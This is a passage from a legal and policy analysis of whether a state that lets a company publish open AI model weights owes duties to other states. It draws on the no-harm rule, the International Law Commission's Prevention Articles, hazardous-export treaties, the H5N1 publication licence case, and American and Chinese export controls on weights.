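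The earlier illustration can be extended to give a rough estimate of how much harm recalling a model could prevent. Suppose a model adds 15 expected deaths a month and officials discover the danger after one month. If they can withdraw the model, the total stops at 15. If the weights are public, the total reaches 90 over the six months before an equivalent model would have appeared anyway, so 75 of those deaths occur because officials cannot withdraw the model. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. They also assume that the hosted and open versions are equally dangerous, whereas a hosted model usually has safeguards that an attacker cannot simply remove.

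Even a successful recall does not undo all the harm. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a software flaw before June 12 still knew about the flaw after the service went offline.

### Stopping, restoring and paying

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state must stop a wrongful act that is still going on and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation begins with restitution, restoring the situation that existed before the breach, unless that is materially impossible. Compensation covers any damage that restitution does not repair.

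Cessation has some use after a release. While the company's download page remains online, State C can argue that the activity is continuing and demand that State A close the page. Restitution would require that nobody outside the company have the weights, which is materially impossible once thousands of people have copied the model.

The Prevention Articles also provide ways to stop a dangerous activity, but these have the same weakness. Under Article 6, the state of origin can terminate an operator's authorisation if the operator breaks its terms. Under Article 11, a state that fears harm can request consultations and, while they last, ask the state of origin to suspend the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. The International Law Commission requires that state to document its reasons and to have more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". These powers suit a factory,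 which stops polluting when it closes, but for model weights they are of real use only before publication.

State C therefore needs to know about a planned release in time to object. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before its weights were due, so another government would have had a short time to ask for a suspension. If a company announces a model and publishes the weights on the same day, Article 11 is of almost no use to State C.

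That leaves compensation, but State C may be unable to prove the causal link it requires. Compensation also "often cannot restore the situation prevailing prior to the event or accident", which is why the International Law Commission prefers prevention. In paragraph 140 of *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ likewise called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits. It also invited the two countries to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the power plant, whose operation they could still change. State A cannot recall the weights, whatever a later review of its decision finds.

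These authorities concern irreversible harm, but here only the release is certain to be irreversible. After an attack, a hospital in State C can restore its computers from backups but cannot bring back a patient who died. If nobody misuses the model, it does no harm of this kind, however many copies exist. State C therefore has to show a risk of serious harm as well as the permanence of the release. If it can, it can rely on the commentary on Article 3, under which the duty of prevention may require action "by way of abundant caution" against serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty.

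### When does State A breach its duty?

Suppose the company publishes the weights on March 1 and the group attacks on December 1. Under Article 14(3) of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs, so State A is not in breach until December. The ICJ applied this rule in *Bosnian Genocide*, holding in paragraph 431 that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, although the duty to act begins earlier, when the state learns or should have learned of a serious risk.

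The Commission's commentary on Article 14(3) uses *Trail Smelter* as an example and treats the breach there as lasting for as long as the pollution did. This counts against any argument by State C that the article does not apply to the no-harm rule.

The competing view is that a state breaches the no-harm rule by failing to take care. The International Law Commission supports this in its commentary on the Prevention Articles, where compliance depends on the state's conduct. On this view, State A was in breach on March 1. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, defends the same position for solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight. She divides the duty into repairing harm and preventing it, and argues that a state can breach the preventive part before anyone suffers harm. She acknowledges that no judgment had found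 such a breach when she wrote. About two months later, the ICJ's climate opinion strengthened her position by not requiring proof of damage for a breach.

The two views are compatible if State A has more than one duty. The duties to assess a risk and to require prior authorisation call for particular steps, so if State A has not taken those steps by March 1, it has already breached those duties. A duty to prevent the attack concerns an event, so State A cannot breach it until the attack happens. State C could complain about both kinds of breach.

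For an open release, the earlier date makes more sense because March 1 is the last day on which State A can do most of what the duty requires. If the only breach came in December, State C would have no complaint while it could still protect its hospitals, even if State A had plainly been careless. If the breach came in March, State C could ask for a declaration and for help with its defences, provided a court had jurisdiction. But State A might then face complaints about a release that never harmed anyone, possibly from many states at once. A court could limit this burden by granting only a declaration.

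### How far the comparison with geoengineering goes

One form of solar geoengineering would have aircraft spray particles into the stratosphere. It resembles an open release in that no treaty deals with it specifically, one country can act alone, and the effects may reach every other country. Sulyok sets out three readings of the duty of prevention as it applies to such a technology. The strictest forbids its deployment. The middle reading permits it if the state first puts certain safeguards in place, such as an environmental impact assessment and full disclosure. The weakest permits it if the state takes some steps to limit the side effects and deals with the harm that follows.

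Sulyok rejects the weakest reading, partly because harm can be irreversible. She cites Judges Simma and Al-Khasawneh, who wrote in their *Pulp Mills* dissent that a preventive approach is especially convincing where harm would be irreversible. She also relies on the climate opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which called for a stringent standard of care where the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. That opinion concerned the marine environment, so it supports State C only by analogy.

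A government that sprays particles into the sky could stop, but stopping would cause a "termination shock", a rapid rise in temperature with devastating effects. To avoid this, it would have to continue spraying, possibly for centuries. State A has no way to stop the use of weights once they are published. Care beforehand therefore matters more for releasing weights than for spraying.

Geoengineering is harder to defend in another respect, because the particles would alter the weather even if no one misused them. Under Sulyok's strictest reading, a state could not deploy the technology unless it could rule out transboundary harm with certainty. Applied to AI, that reading would forbid the release of nearly every capable open model, because no tester can rule out misuse with certainty. It would also turn due diligence into a guarantee against harm. The middle reading fits open weights better.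 Under it, State A could allow the release but would need to have the safeguards in place by the day of publication.

### What State A still owes after the release

Article 12 of the Prevention Articles requires the states concerned to exchange information that would help prevent harm, and this duty can continue after the activity has ended. The International Law Commission gives the example of nuclear waste, which still needs monitoring after the activity that produced it is over. Weights on other people's computers also remain a hazard after the company has finished publishing them, but a government is less likely to know where those copies are than where its nuclear waste is.

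Suppose testers in State A discover in May that the model can break into a computer system that many hospitals use. Under Article 12, State A should tell State C quickly enough for the hospitals to act. If State C detects attacks that appear to involve the model, it should tell State A. The Commission suggests that states can share information of interest to many states through international organisations, which would be sensible for a model that people around the world have downloaded.

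Article 13 adds a duty to inform the public likely to be affected. Attackers might learn the method from a detailed public warning, so State A could first give the details to State C's officials and the software's manufacturer, and tell the public once a fix was available.

Articles 16 and 17 require the state of origin to prepare contingency plans for emergencies and to notify the states at risk without delay. *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania had to pay for not warning British ships about mines in its waters, gives State C a second basis for demanding a warning. If State A's intelligence service learned that the group was about to attack State C's hospitals, its silence would be hard to defend. The precedent does not fit exactly, though, because the mines were in Albania's own territory and the group is in State B.

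No provision expressly obliges State A to help State C defend itself. State C could try to derive such a duty from Article 3, which requires a state to minimise a risk that it cannot prevent, and from Article 4, which requires the states concerned to cooperate in good faith, but the legal basis is weak. State A might pay for urgent repairs to widely used software, or give State C's hospitals early access to a strong closed model so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. There is a good policy argument for such help. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that societal preparedness, together with technical safeguards and new standards, could make open models safer.

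All these duties under the Prevention Articles also depend on whether the articles cover the release, which is doubtful when the harm comes from deliberate misuse. Of these, the duty to warn is the one State C could most plausibly base on customary law instead.

### Compensation without fault

If State A takes every reasonable precaution and the attack happens anyway, the victims have no claim for breach of the no-harm rule. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) were written for this situation. Under them, the operator of the hazardous activity should normally pay without proof of fault, though national law may cap the amount. If the operator cannot cover the damage, industry or state funds can supply the rest. The state still has a separate duty of prevention even when the operator pays. States have themselves accepted this kind of liability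 essentially only for activities in outer space.

Suppose, for example, that the attack costs State C's hospitals $100 million and the law caps the company's liability at $40 million. An industry fund might pay another $50 million and State A the last $10 million. The hospitals would not have to show that anyone in State A had been careless, but they would still have to connect the damage to the model.

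State C cannot simply invoke the 2006 principles in court. They are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish which of them reflect customary law. They also have the same scope as the Prevention Articles, including the requirement of physical consequences.

It is also unclear who the operator would be. The International Law Commission treats the operator as the person who is functionally in command or control of the activity, or who supervises it. The company controlled the publication, but the group in State B controls the model during the attack, and a criminal gang is unlikely to pay. The Commission allows states to designate someone else by agreement or by law, so a treaty could make the developer pay. The developer would then face claims for years over copies that strangers had altered, and insurers would find that risk hard to price. A cap and a time limit would make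 the arrangement more practical, but victims whose losses were very large or came late would not be fully compensated.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) draws principles for AI harm that crosses borders from existing schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. They include strict liability, pooled compensation funds and "channelling", which directs claims to one designated party. In an example close to State C's problem, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives people false health information. The local company's liability is relatively clear, but the law on the foreign developer's liability is unsettled. State C's position is worse because the group that used the model against it is not a business that is easy to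 find and sue.

Tran also doubts that governments will readily agree to such a scheme. Spending public money on the risks of private AI companies is harder to justify than spending it on vaccines, which clearly benefit the public, and states competing over AI have little incentive to accept binding liability. Tran offers principles for a future scheme but does not propose a particular institution, so the work does not give State C's patients a way to get compensation now.

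### Why permanence may not count for much

The benefits of a release are also permanent. The June order cut foreign users off from two models because one government had a concern about one of them. Haitham Mengad, the co-founder of a music start-up, quoted in the newspaper Dawn, called Fable a "game-changing" model and saw its withdrawal as a powerful argument for open alternatives. A hospital in State C that runs an open model on its own machines does not depend on State A's government in this way.

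Other countries may need open models even when hosted ones are available. A contributor to Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch, and will adapt open ones to local languages and legal frameworks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a healthy mix of open and proprietary models lets defensive AI tools spread widely. A court should weigh these benefits when deciding what care was reasonable, especially if State C receives some of them, but they do not remove the need for care. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

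State A could also point out that most irreversible acts are lawful. A chemist who publishes a discovery cannot make readers forget it, and nobody expects governments to forbid all such publications. That is true, but permanence matters in proportion to the harm that might follow. State A hardly needs to think about a weak model that writes mediocre poems, even though it is as impossible to recall as a powerful one. Permanence adds most to State C's case when the model has a dangerous ability that testers already know about.

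Staged release would let State A keep some control for longer. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and offered the public Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards. The developer of an open model could start with a hosted version, then give a few vetted users access, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Until the weights leave its servers, the developer can stop the release, and State A can order it to. If vetted users receive the weights, a single leak could have the same effect as publication, so the early stages are safer when the model stays on the developer's servers.

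## Is publishing weights like exporting a hazard?

When State A lets its company publish a dangerous model, a known hazard leaves its territory for other countries, much as when a firm ships toxic waste or arms abroad. Governments have detailed rules for those shipments, and State C would like to apply them to model weights. No treaty on hazardous exports covers weights, and most of the treaties' rules depend on a known recipient whom officials can check or who can refuse delivery. The closest comparison is an engineered organism that spreads by itself, because the main duties there apply before release and not at the border. Among export rules, only technology controls have dealt with model weights directly, and the American version exempted published weights.

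### What a likeness can prove

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and only on the subject it covers. Even if a court found that releasing weights was just like exporting waste, State A would have no duty under the treaty on waste.

China and the United States are the two most likely candidates for State A. China has joined the four treaties compared here, which cover waste, chemicals, arms and modified organisms. The United States has joined none of them, so they would not bind it even if its companies were exporting hazardous chemicals.

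State C can still use the comparisons as evidence of what careful governments do when something dangerous leaves their territory, which is relevant to what due diligence requires. But State A can reasonably reply that if customary law already required notice and consent for every hazardous export, governments would have had less need to negotiate separate treaties for waste, pesticides and arms.

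Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) does bind every member of the United Nations. It requires all states to control exports of materials and technology that could help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. State C could argue that a model able to guide someone through making a pathogen is such technology. However, the resolution applies only to technology already covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists, so it adds little if none of these covers the model.

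### Waste and chemicals

Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a state may not let hazardous waste leave until the importing state has agreed in writing, a procedure known as prior informed consent. The exporting state, or the exporter acting through it, first describes the waste and its destination. The importing state can agree, set conditions, refuse or ask for more information. The exporting state also needs confirmation that the exporter has a contract with a disposal company that will handle the waste safely. If that contract cannot be carried out and nobody finds a safe alternative within 90 days, the exporter must normally take the waste back.

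The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 has a lighter procedure for listed pesticides and industrial chemicals. Each party declares in advance whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting parties must make their companies follow that decision. A country that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop producing it for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a local manufacturer. Adding a chemical to the list requires consensus, and a few countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006. A list of AI models updated this slowly would be out of date before anyone used it.

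An open release reaches every country at once, so requiring prior informed consent would give each of the other 192 UN members a veto. If each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agreed would be about 15%. The Prevention Articles do not give a veto even to the states most at risk, so State C would be claiming more by analogy than it could under the articles themselves.

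Under a consent rule, State C also could not protect itself by refusing the model. A country that refuses a waste shipment protects its own people because the danger is greatest where the waste arrives. The danger to State C comes from weights that arrived in State B, so if State C had refused the model and State B had accepted it, the group would still have carried out the same attack.

### Arms

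The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 fits State C's position better because it makes exports depend on what the recipient might do to other people. Under Article 6, a state may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, for terrorism or for organised crime. It must also consider measures that would reduce the danger. If an "overriding risk" remains, the exporting state must refuse, but the treaty gives the people who might be attacked no say in that decision.

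Suppose a police force in State B orders 500 rifles. Officials in State A can look at how the force has behaved, ask for assurances about who will use the rifles, and refuse the licence. They cannot vet everyone who might download a model's weights. If they treat the whole world as the recipient, they can be almost certain that it includes a criminal, so the answer to whether the model "could" be used for terrorism is always yes. They would have to judge the model instead of its recipients, asking how much it would help an attacker and whether that outweighs its value to everyone else. This is a sensible test, but it is much closer to the assessment under the no-harm rule than to ordinary arms licensing.

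The treaty also covers only conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, and their ammunition and parts. Like the *Alabama* arbitration, it is therefore hard to apply to general-purpose models.

### Organisms that spread by themselves

A gene drive is engineered DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. In one common design it copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring receive it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In an idealised population with random mating and no effect on the animals' survival or reproduction, a drive present in a share *q* of gene copies reaches 2*q* − *q*² in the next generation. Starting from 1%, it would reach about 92% in eight generations, whereas an ordinary gene would stay near 1%. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a government that permits a release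 may be deciding for its neighbours as well.

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 has separate rules for deliberate and unintentional movements of living modified organisms between countries. When someone deliberately sends an organism to another country for release into the environment, the importing state must receive notice and give its consent before the first shipment. For unintentional movements, Article 16 requires each party to take appropriate measures to prevent them, such as a risk assessment before the first release. Article 17 applies once a party knows of a release that may lead to an organism crossing a border and having significant adverse effects on biodiversity, with risks to human health also taken into account. That party must notify the states that may be affected, describe the organism and the possible harm, and consult them immediately so that they can respond.

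Articles 16 and 17 apply even where there is no recipient or customs post, and they do not let neighbouring states veto a release. The releasing state assesses the danger while it can still prevent the release, and it warns other states if the organism may spread. This is close to what State C can reasonably ask of State A. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's parent treaty, went further for gene drives, calling on governments to consider releases only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit the harm. The decision was a recommendation, but in it governments asked for more care where a release may be irreversible.

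State A could object that the rules on unintentional movement are the wrong ones to use, because its company intends the weights to reach other countries. The rules on deliberate shipments would bring back the veto. This is a fair objection to a strict analogy, but State C could answer that the veto is meant to protect a single importing country, and an open release has no single importer.

State A's second objection is stronger. A gene drive spreads and takes effect without anyone's help, whereas the harm from weights depends on people's choices. The Protocol also covers only living organisms.

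### The licence to publish a paper

In 2011 a team led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The team wanted to publish its methods in the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government held that sending the manuscript abroad was an export of controlled technology and needed a licence under the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Fouchier applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared in June.

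Erasmus went to court to establish that it should not have needed a licence. The EU regulation exempted basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but in September 2013 a district court held that neither exemption applied. The court reasoned that the research had a practical aim and that the team had added its own steps to published methods. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It did not decide whether scientists need a licence to publish, because it considered that Erasmus had no remaining interest in the case once it had the licence.

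The dispute is the best example of a government treating publication itself as the export of a hazard. It also shows a weakness in State A's argument that published weights are exempt, because weights are still private before their release. If intending to publish were enough to make information public, a company could avoid any licence requirement by giving even the most dangerous technology to everyone. The Dutch government avoided that result by applying its control earlier, when the manuscript went to a known journal at a known address.

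A model release often has a similar step. If a company in State A uploads its weights to a repository run by a foreign firm, that firm is a recipient, and State A could require a license for the transfer. The company could easily evade this control by putting the files on its own website instead. Still, the example shows that a state can control the first transfer even when there is no final recipient.

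The case is weak authority for State C. It concerned the Dutch government's powers under European law, not a duty owed to other states, and the only ruling on the main question was later set aside. A comparable paper from an American team had already appeared in *Nature* in May 2012, and the licence changed nothing in the published article. The case therefore shows that a state can review a publication, but not that doing so makes anyone safer.

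### Why published information is usually exempt

Governments that control dual-use exports normally exempt information in the public domain. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding group of about 40 states that coordinates these controls, exempts technology and software available without restrictions on their further spread. Licensing information that anyone can already read would protect nobody, and requiring a licence for every scientific paper would heavily burden research.

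Free speech is another reason, particularly in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, but argues that any licensing scheme for them should include speech protections anyway.

Exempting published information from export controls is a policy choice, and governments have sometimes withdrawn the exemption. In the late 1990s, American rules let people export a printed book of strong encryption code but required a licence to post the same code online. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for a printable pistol, after people had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times. Since 2020, American export rules have covered some gun files that are ready for a 3D printer, even if they are on a public website.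 These files are more like weights than a textbook is, because a machine can run them without the user understanding how they work.

China went further with a 2025 rule on rare-earth technology. The rule exempted technology that was already public but penalised anyone who published controlled technology without permission, according to Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025). China suspended the rule a month later during a trade truce with the United States, but it still shows that a government can draft an exemption for past publications that does not cover future ones.

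### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied export controls directly to model weights for the first time. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains, the rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. A model counted as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level BIS believed no existing model had reached.

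The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. For example, if a company had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer. BIS was in effect applying the idea of marginal risk, since restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a stronger model. But each large open release would have loosened the controls on closed models, even if the release had been a mistake.

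Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, and the National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that BIS could have revived it without notice. BIS formally rescinded it on November 16, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

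State A could cite this history as evidence that a leading AI power examined model weights closely and chose not to restrict open ones. That is relevant to what governments consider reasonable, but the exemption was part of a rule meant to keep American technology from rivals. BIS was not deciding what the United States owed to people who might be attacked with the help of a published model.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

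BIS traditionally judged whether software had been exported by whether the customer received any code. Wiley's alert explains that putting software online for download outside the United States counted as an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server did not if they could not download it.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic departed from that position by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two hosted models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the government's letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. The claims that a model is a controlled item and that access to it is an export were both new. The difficulty,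 according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that the weights stay in the United States while customers abroad use the model's capabilities.

The November rule raises the same question about computing power. It requires a licence for some exports of advanced chips to data centres that will rent large amounts of capacity to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that the bill has not become law. A court might therefore find that BIS has exceeded its powers.

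This dispute matters less for open weights than it might seem. When someone in State B downloads a model from a server in State A, the files cross a border, so the transfer is an export even on the traditional view. It is free of control because published information is exempt, and a broader definition of "export" does not change that exemption. American policy in June 2026 could therefore restrict the use of a model on its developer's servers, while an equally capable model would probably have escaped the rules once its weights were public.

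State C could call this inconsistent, with some justification. A government that considers it dangerous for foreigners to send requests to a monitored model can hardly claim that giving them the unmonitored weights of an equally capable model carries no risk. The June order would therefore help prove that the danger was foreseeable, but not that the United States had a duty to other countries, because the order was based on American national security.

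### China's draft takes the opposite approach

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranks among the world's ten best on some public measure. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by October 20, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3.

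Under the Chinese draft, open releases would count as exports, but the licence would be automatic, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Hosted access would need no licence, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The draft thus treats transferring weights as an export and using a hosted model as a service, which is close to the traditional American view. It differs from American practice mainly in that publishing a new model would not take it outside the licensing system.

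An automatic licence provides little safety review. Exporters already have to register, although the catalogue is still a draft. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then went ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. But registration gives the government advance knowledge of a release, so if State A had such a system, it could not easily claim ignorance.

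The draft is stricter about some abilities. It would prohibit exports of certain AI systems that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports a similar ban on specified techniques for modifying pathogens. The ministry explained that malicious-code technology in the hands of non-state actors could threaten the shared security of humanity, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that happened to have such an ability. Akin describes the scope of the controls as unsettled, and the catalogue was still a draft in mid-November.

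ChinaTalk also points out that companies have a reason to publish their strongest models before the final rule takes effect, because the draft exempts models that are already public. A government that announces a control on publication months in advance may therefore bring forward the releases it is worried about.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. If so, the most obvious one in the State A case is the company's decision to publish, because until then only one company and a small number of copies are involved, and the government has power over both.

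Computing hardware is another point of control, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which are physical goods that pass through customs. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed case-by-case exports of a class of powerful Nvidia chips to China. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. Such a condition could restrict the weights before their release, but only while the developer depends on the supplier's chips. Hardware controls are much less effective against a group that wants to run a finished model, because it needs far fewer chips.

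Controls on downloading the weights look least promising. A contributor to Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

State C is right that publishing weights resembles exporting a hazard in basic ways. The danger begins in State A, State A can often learn of it in advance, and people elsewhere may suffer from a decision they had no part in. Export law supports the general idea that a government should examine a hazard before letting it leave the country. Governments also accept some responsibility for what foreigners will do with their exports, which is why the arms treaty and most dual-use licensing exist.

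Publishing weights differs most from exporting a hazard in how states can control it. Nobody orders an open model, so there is no buyer to investigate. There is also no shipment for customs officers to stop or for the importing state to refuse. That state can ban the model on its own territory, as some politicians propose for foreign open models, but a ban does not affect copies in other countries.

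A country that exports its toxic waste gets rid of the danger, but State A remains exposed after the release because its own hospitals can be attacked too. This gives State A a reason to be careful that a waste exporter lacks, but it may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release brings the world $100 million of benefits and $300 million of harm. State A receives 40% of the benefits because the company and many of its customers are there, and suffers 5% of the harm because its hospitals are well defended. Its net gain is $25 million, so a government that considered only its own interests would allow the release, although the rest of the world would lose $225 million.

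Recipients benefit from open weights, as they do from useful chemicals and may from a gene drive against malaria. An importer of toxic waste usually gains little beyond a fee, so a rule based only on the waste trade would leave out what recipients lose when State A blocks a release.

| Comparison | What the sending state must do | Who can refuse | Where control applies | Main difference from open weights |
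|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste (Basel) | Notify and wait for written consent | Importing and transit states | Before each shipment, and at the border | No importing state whose refusal would protect State C |
| Listed chemicals (Rotterdam) | Make exporters respect import decisions | Importing state | Export of a listed chemical | Listing is slow, and refusal protects only the importer |
| Arms (Arms Trade Treaty) | Assess likely misuse and refuse if the risk is overriding | Exporting state | Export licence | No known buyer; most uses are peaceful |
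| Gene drives (Cartagena, Articles 16 and 17) | Take preventive measures; warn and consult affected states | Releasing state | Before release, then by notice | Organisms spread without human decisions |
| Dangerous research (H5N1) | Nothing under international law; the Dutch government chose to require a licence | Publishing state | Before the manuscript leaves | The appeal court left the licence question open |
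| Dual-use technology | Apply its own control list | Exporting state | Transfer of technology | Published information is usually exempt |

Gene drives are the closest comparison because the sending state makes its important decisions before an irreversible release, and no single recipient controls what follows. The comparison supports a duty on State A to assess a model in advance and warn others of a serious danger, but not a right for State C to forbid the release. The H5N1 case shows how a government can review research before publication, but State C must still establish that customary law imposes the duty.

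## Do governments treat open release as something they must prevent?

Governments do not so far appear to treat open release as something they must prevent. The United States and China both encourage developers to publish weights, and officials who propose restrictions usually cite national security, stolen technology or dependence on a foreign supplier rather than a duty to other states. This makes it very hard to argue that customary law contains a specific duty to stop open releases. A state harmed by a release could better argue that a general duty of care applies to open releases as it does to other hazards. Official support for open models weakens this argument less.

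### Why official attitudes matter to the law

Customary law depends on both what states do and why they do it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the ICJ observed that states follow many habits, such as diplomatic ceremony, out of courtesy, convenience or tradition, and that these habits do not make law. Likewise, if State A blocks a release to protect a trade secret, its decision is not evidence that it owed other states anything.

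If State C claimed that customary law forbids states to allow the open release of any model that can attack computer networks, it would have to show that states generally stop such releases and do so because they believe the law requires it. The Court also looked for the participation of states whose interests a rule specially affects. Here those would include the few states whose companies can train such models, and their policies are evidence against such a rule.

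State C can reply that a general rule covers new technology without new state practice for each invention. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that humanitarian law applied to those weapons even though most of that law's principles predated them. But the court did not find a specific customary ban on using them, partly because a number of states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades. Government support for a technology can thus keep a specific ban from emerging while the general rules still apply to it.

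The no-harm rule is the general rule State C needs, though scholars dispute whether it covers publication. If it does, government policy still matters as evidence of how much care states consider reasonable.

How a state defends its conduct is also evidence of whether it accepts a duty. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by pointing to an exception within that rule. If State A answered a complaint by producing its test results, it would be acting as if it had a duty to take care, whereas it would be denying that duty if it answered that its companies' publications were no concern of State C's.

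### American policy

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights in 2024 under President Biden. It advised against restricting them at that time because it considered the evidence insufficient, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Its chapter on foreign affairs, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warns that rival countries could use American weights in military and intelligence work. The chapter is mostly about American security and influence and does not mention a legal duty to other states. NTIA also assumed that a country wanting to prohibit open weights would have to block its own citizens' access to foreign websites, which puts the burden on the receiving state.

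The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It promised a supportive environment for them and left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), the plan "resoundingly endorsed" open models. A government that believed it had to prevent some releases would not normally leave the decision to the developer. But the best open models of July 2025 were much less capable of computer attacks than those of a year later, so the plan is limited evidence of what the administration thinks it may allow now.

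In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which developers could submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials told American companies at a closed meeting on August 4 that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested under the programme. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

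The August decision does not prove that a leading power sees no need for care over open weights, though State A might argue that it does. The United States is not the state of origin of a Chinese model, so the no-harm rule does not oblige it to test one, and it could decline to do so while still believing that China should have. American testers had also published an assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks before the meeting. The decision would be better evidence of how Washington sees its own duties if it also exempted American open models, but the newspaper's account leaves unclear whether it did.

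The other American measures also concern models coming into the country. In July the New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban (cited in The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over "distillation", training one model on another's outputs.

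On November 20 the chairmen of two House committees went further and recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Congress had not adopted these proposals by early December. The measures Eastland expected in the annual defence bill deal with chips and chipmaking machines (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

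None of these measures would stop an American company from publishing weights. Keeping Kimi K3 off federal computers protects the United States from a foreign model, but the no-harm rule would require the United States to protect other countries from American models.

Industry has lobbied against restrictions. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that thirty-two technology companies and industry organisations signed a letter on July 24 asking policymakers to support open weights, and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress on December 2 to preserve access to them. The Decoder notes that most of the large companies behind the July letter have a business interest in open models. These appeals affect customary law only if governments act on them, because industry lobbying is not state practice.

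### Chinese policy

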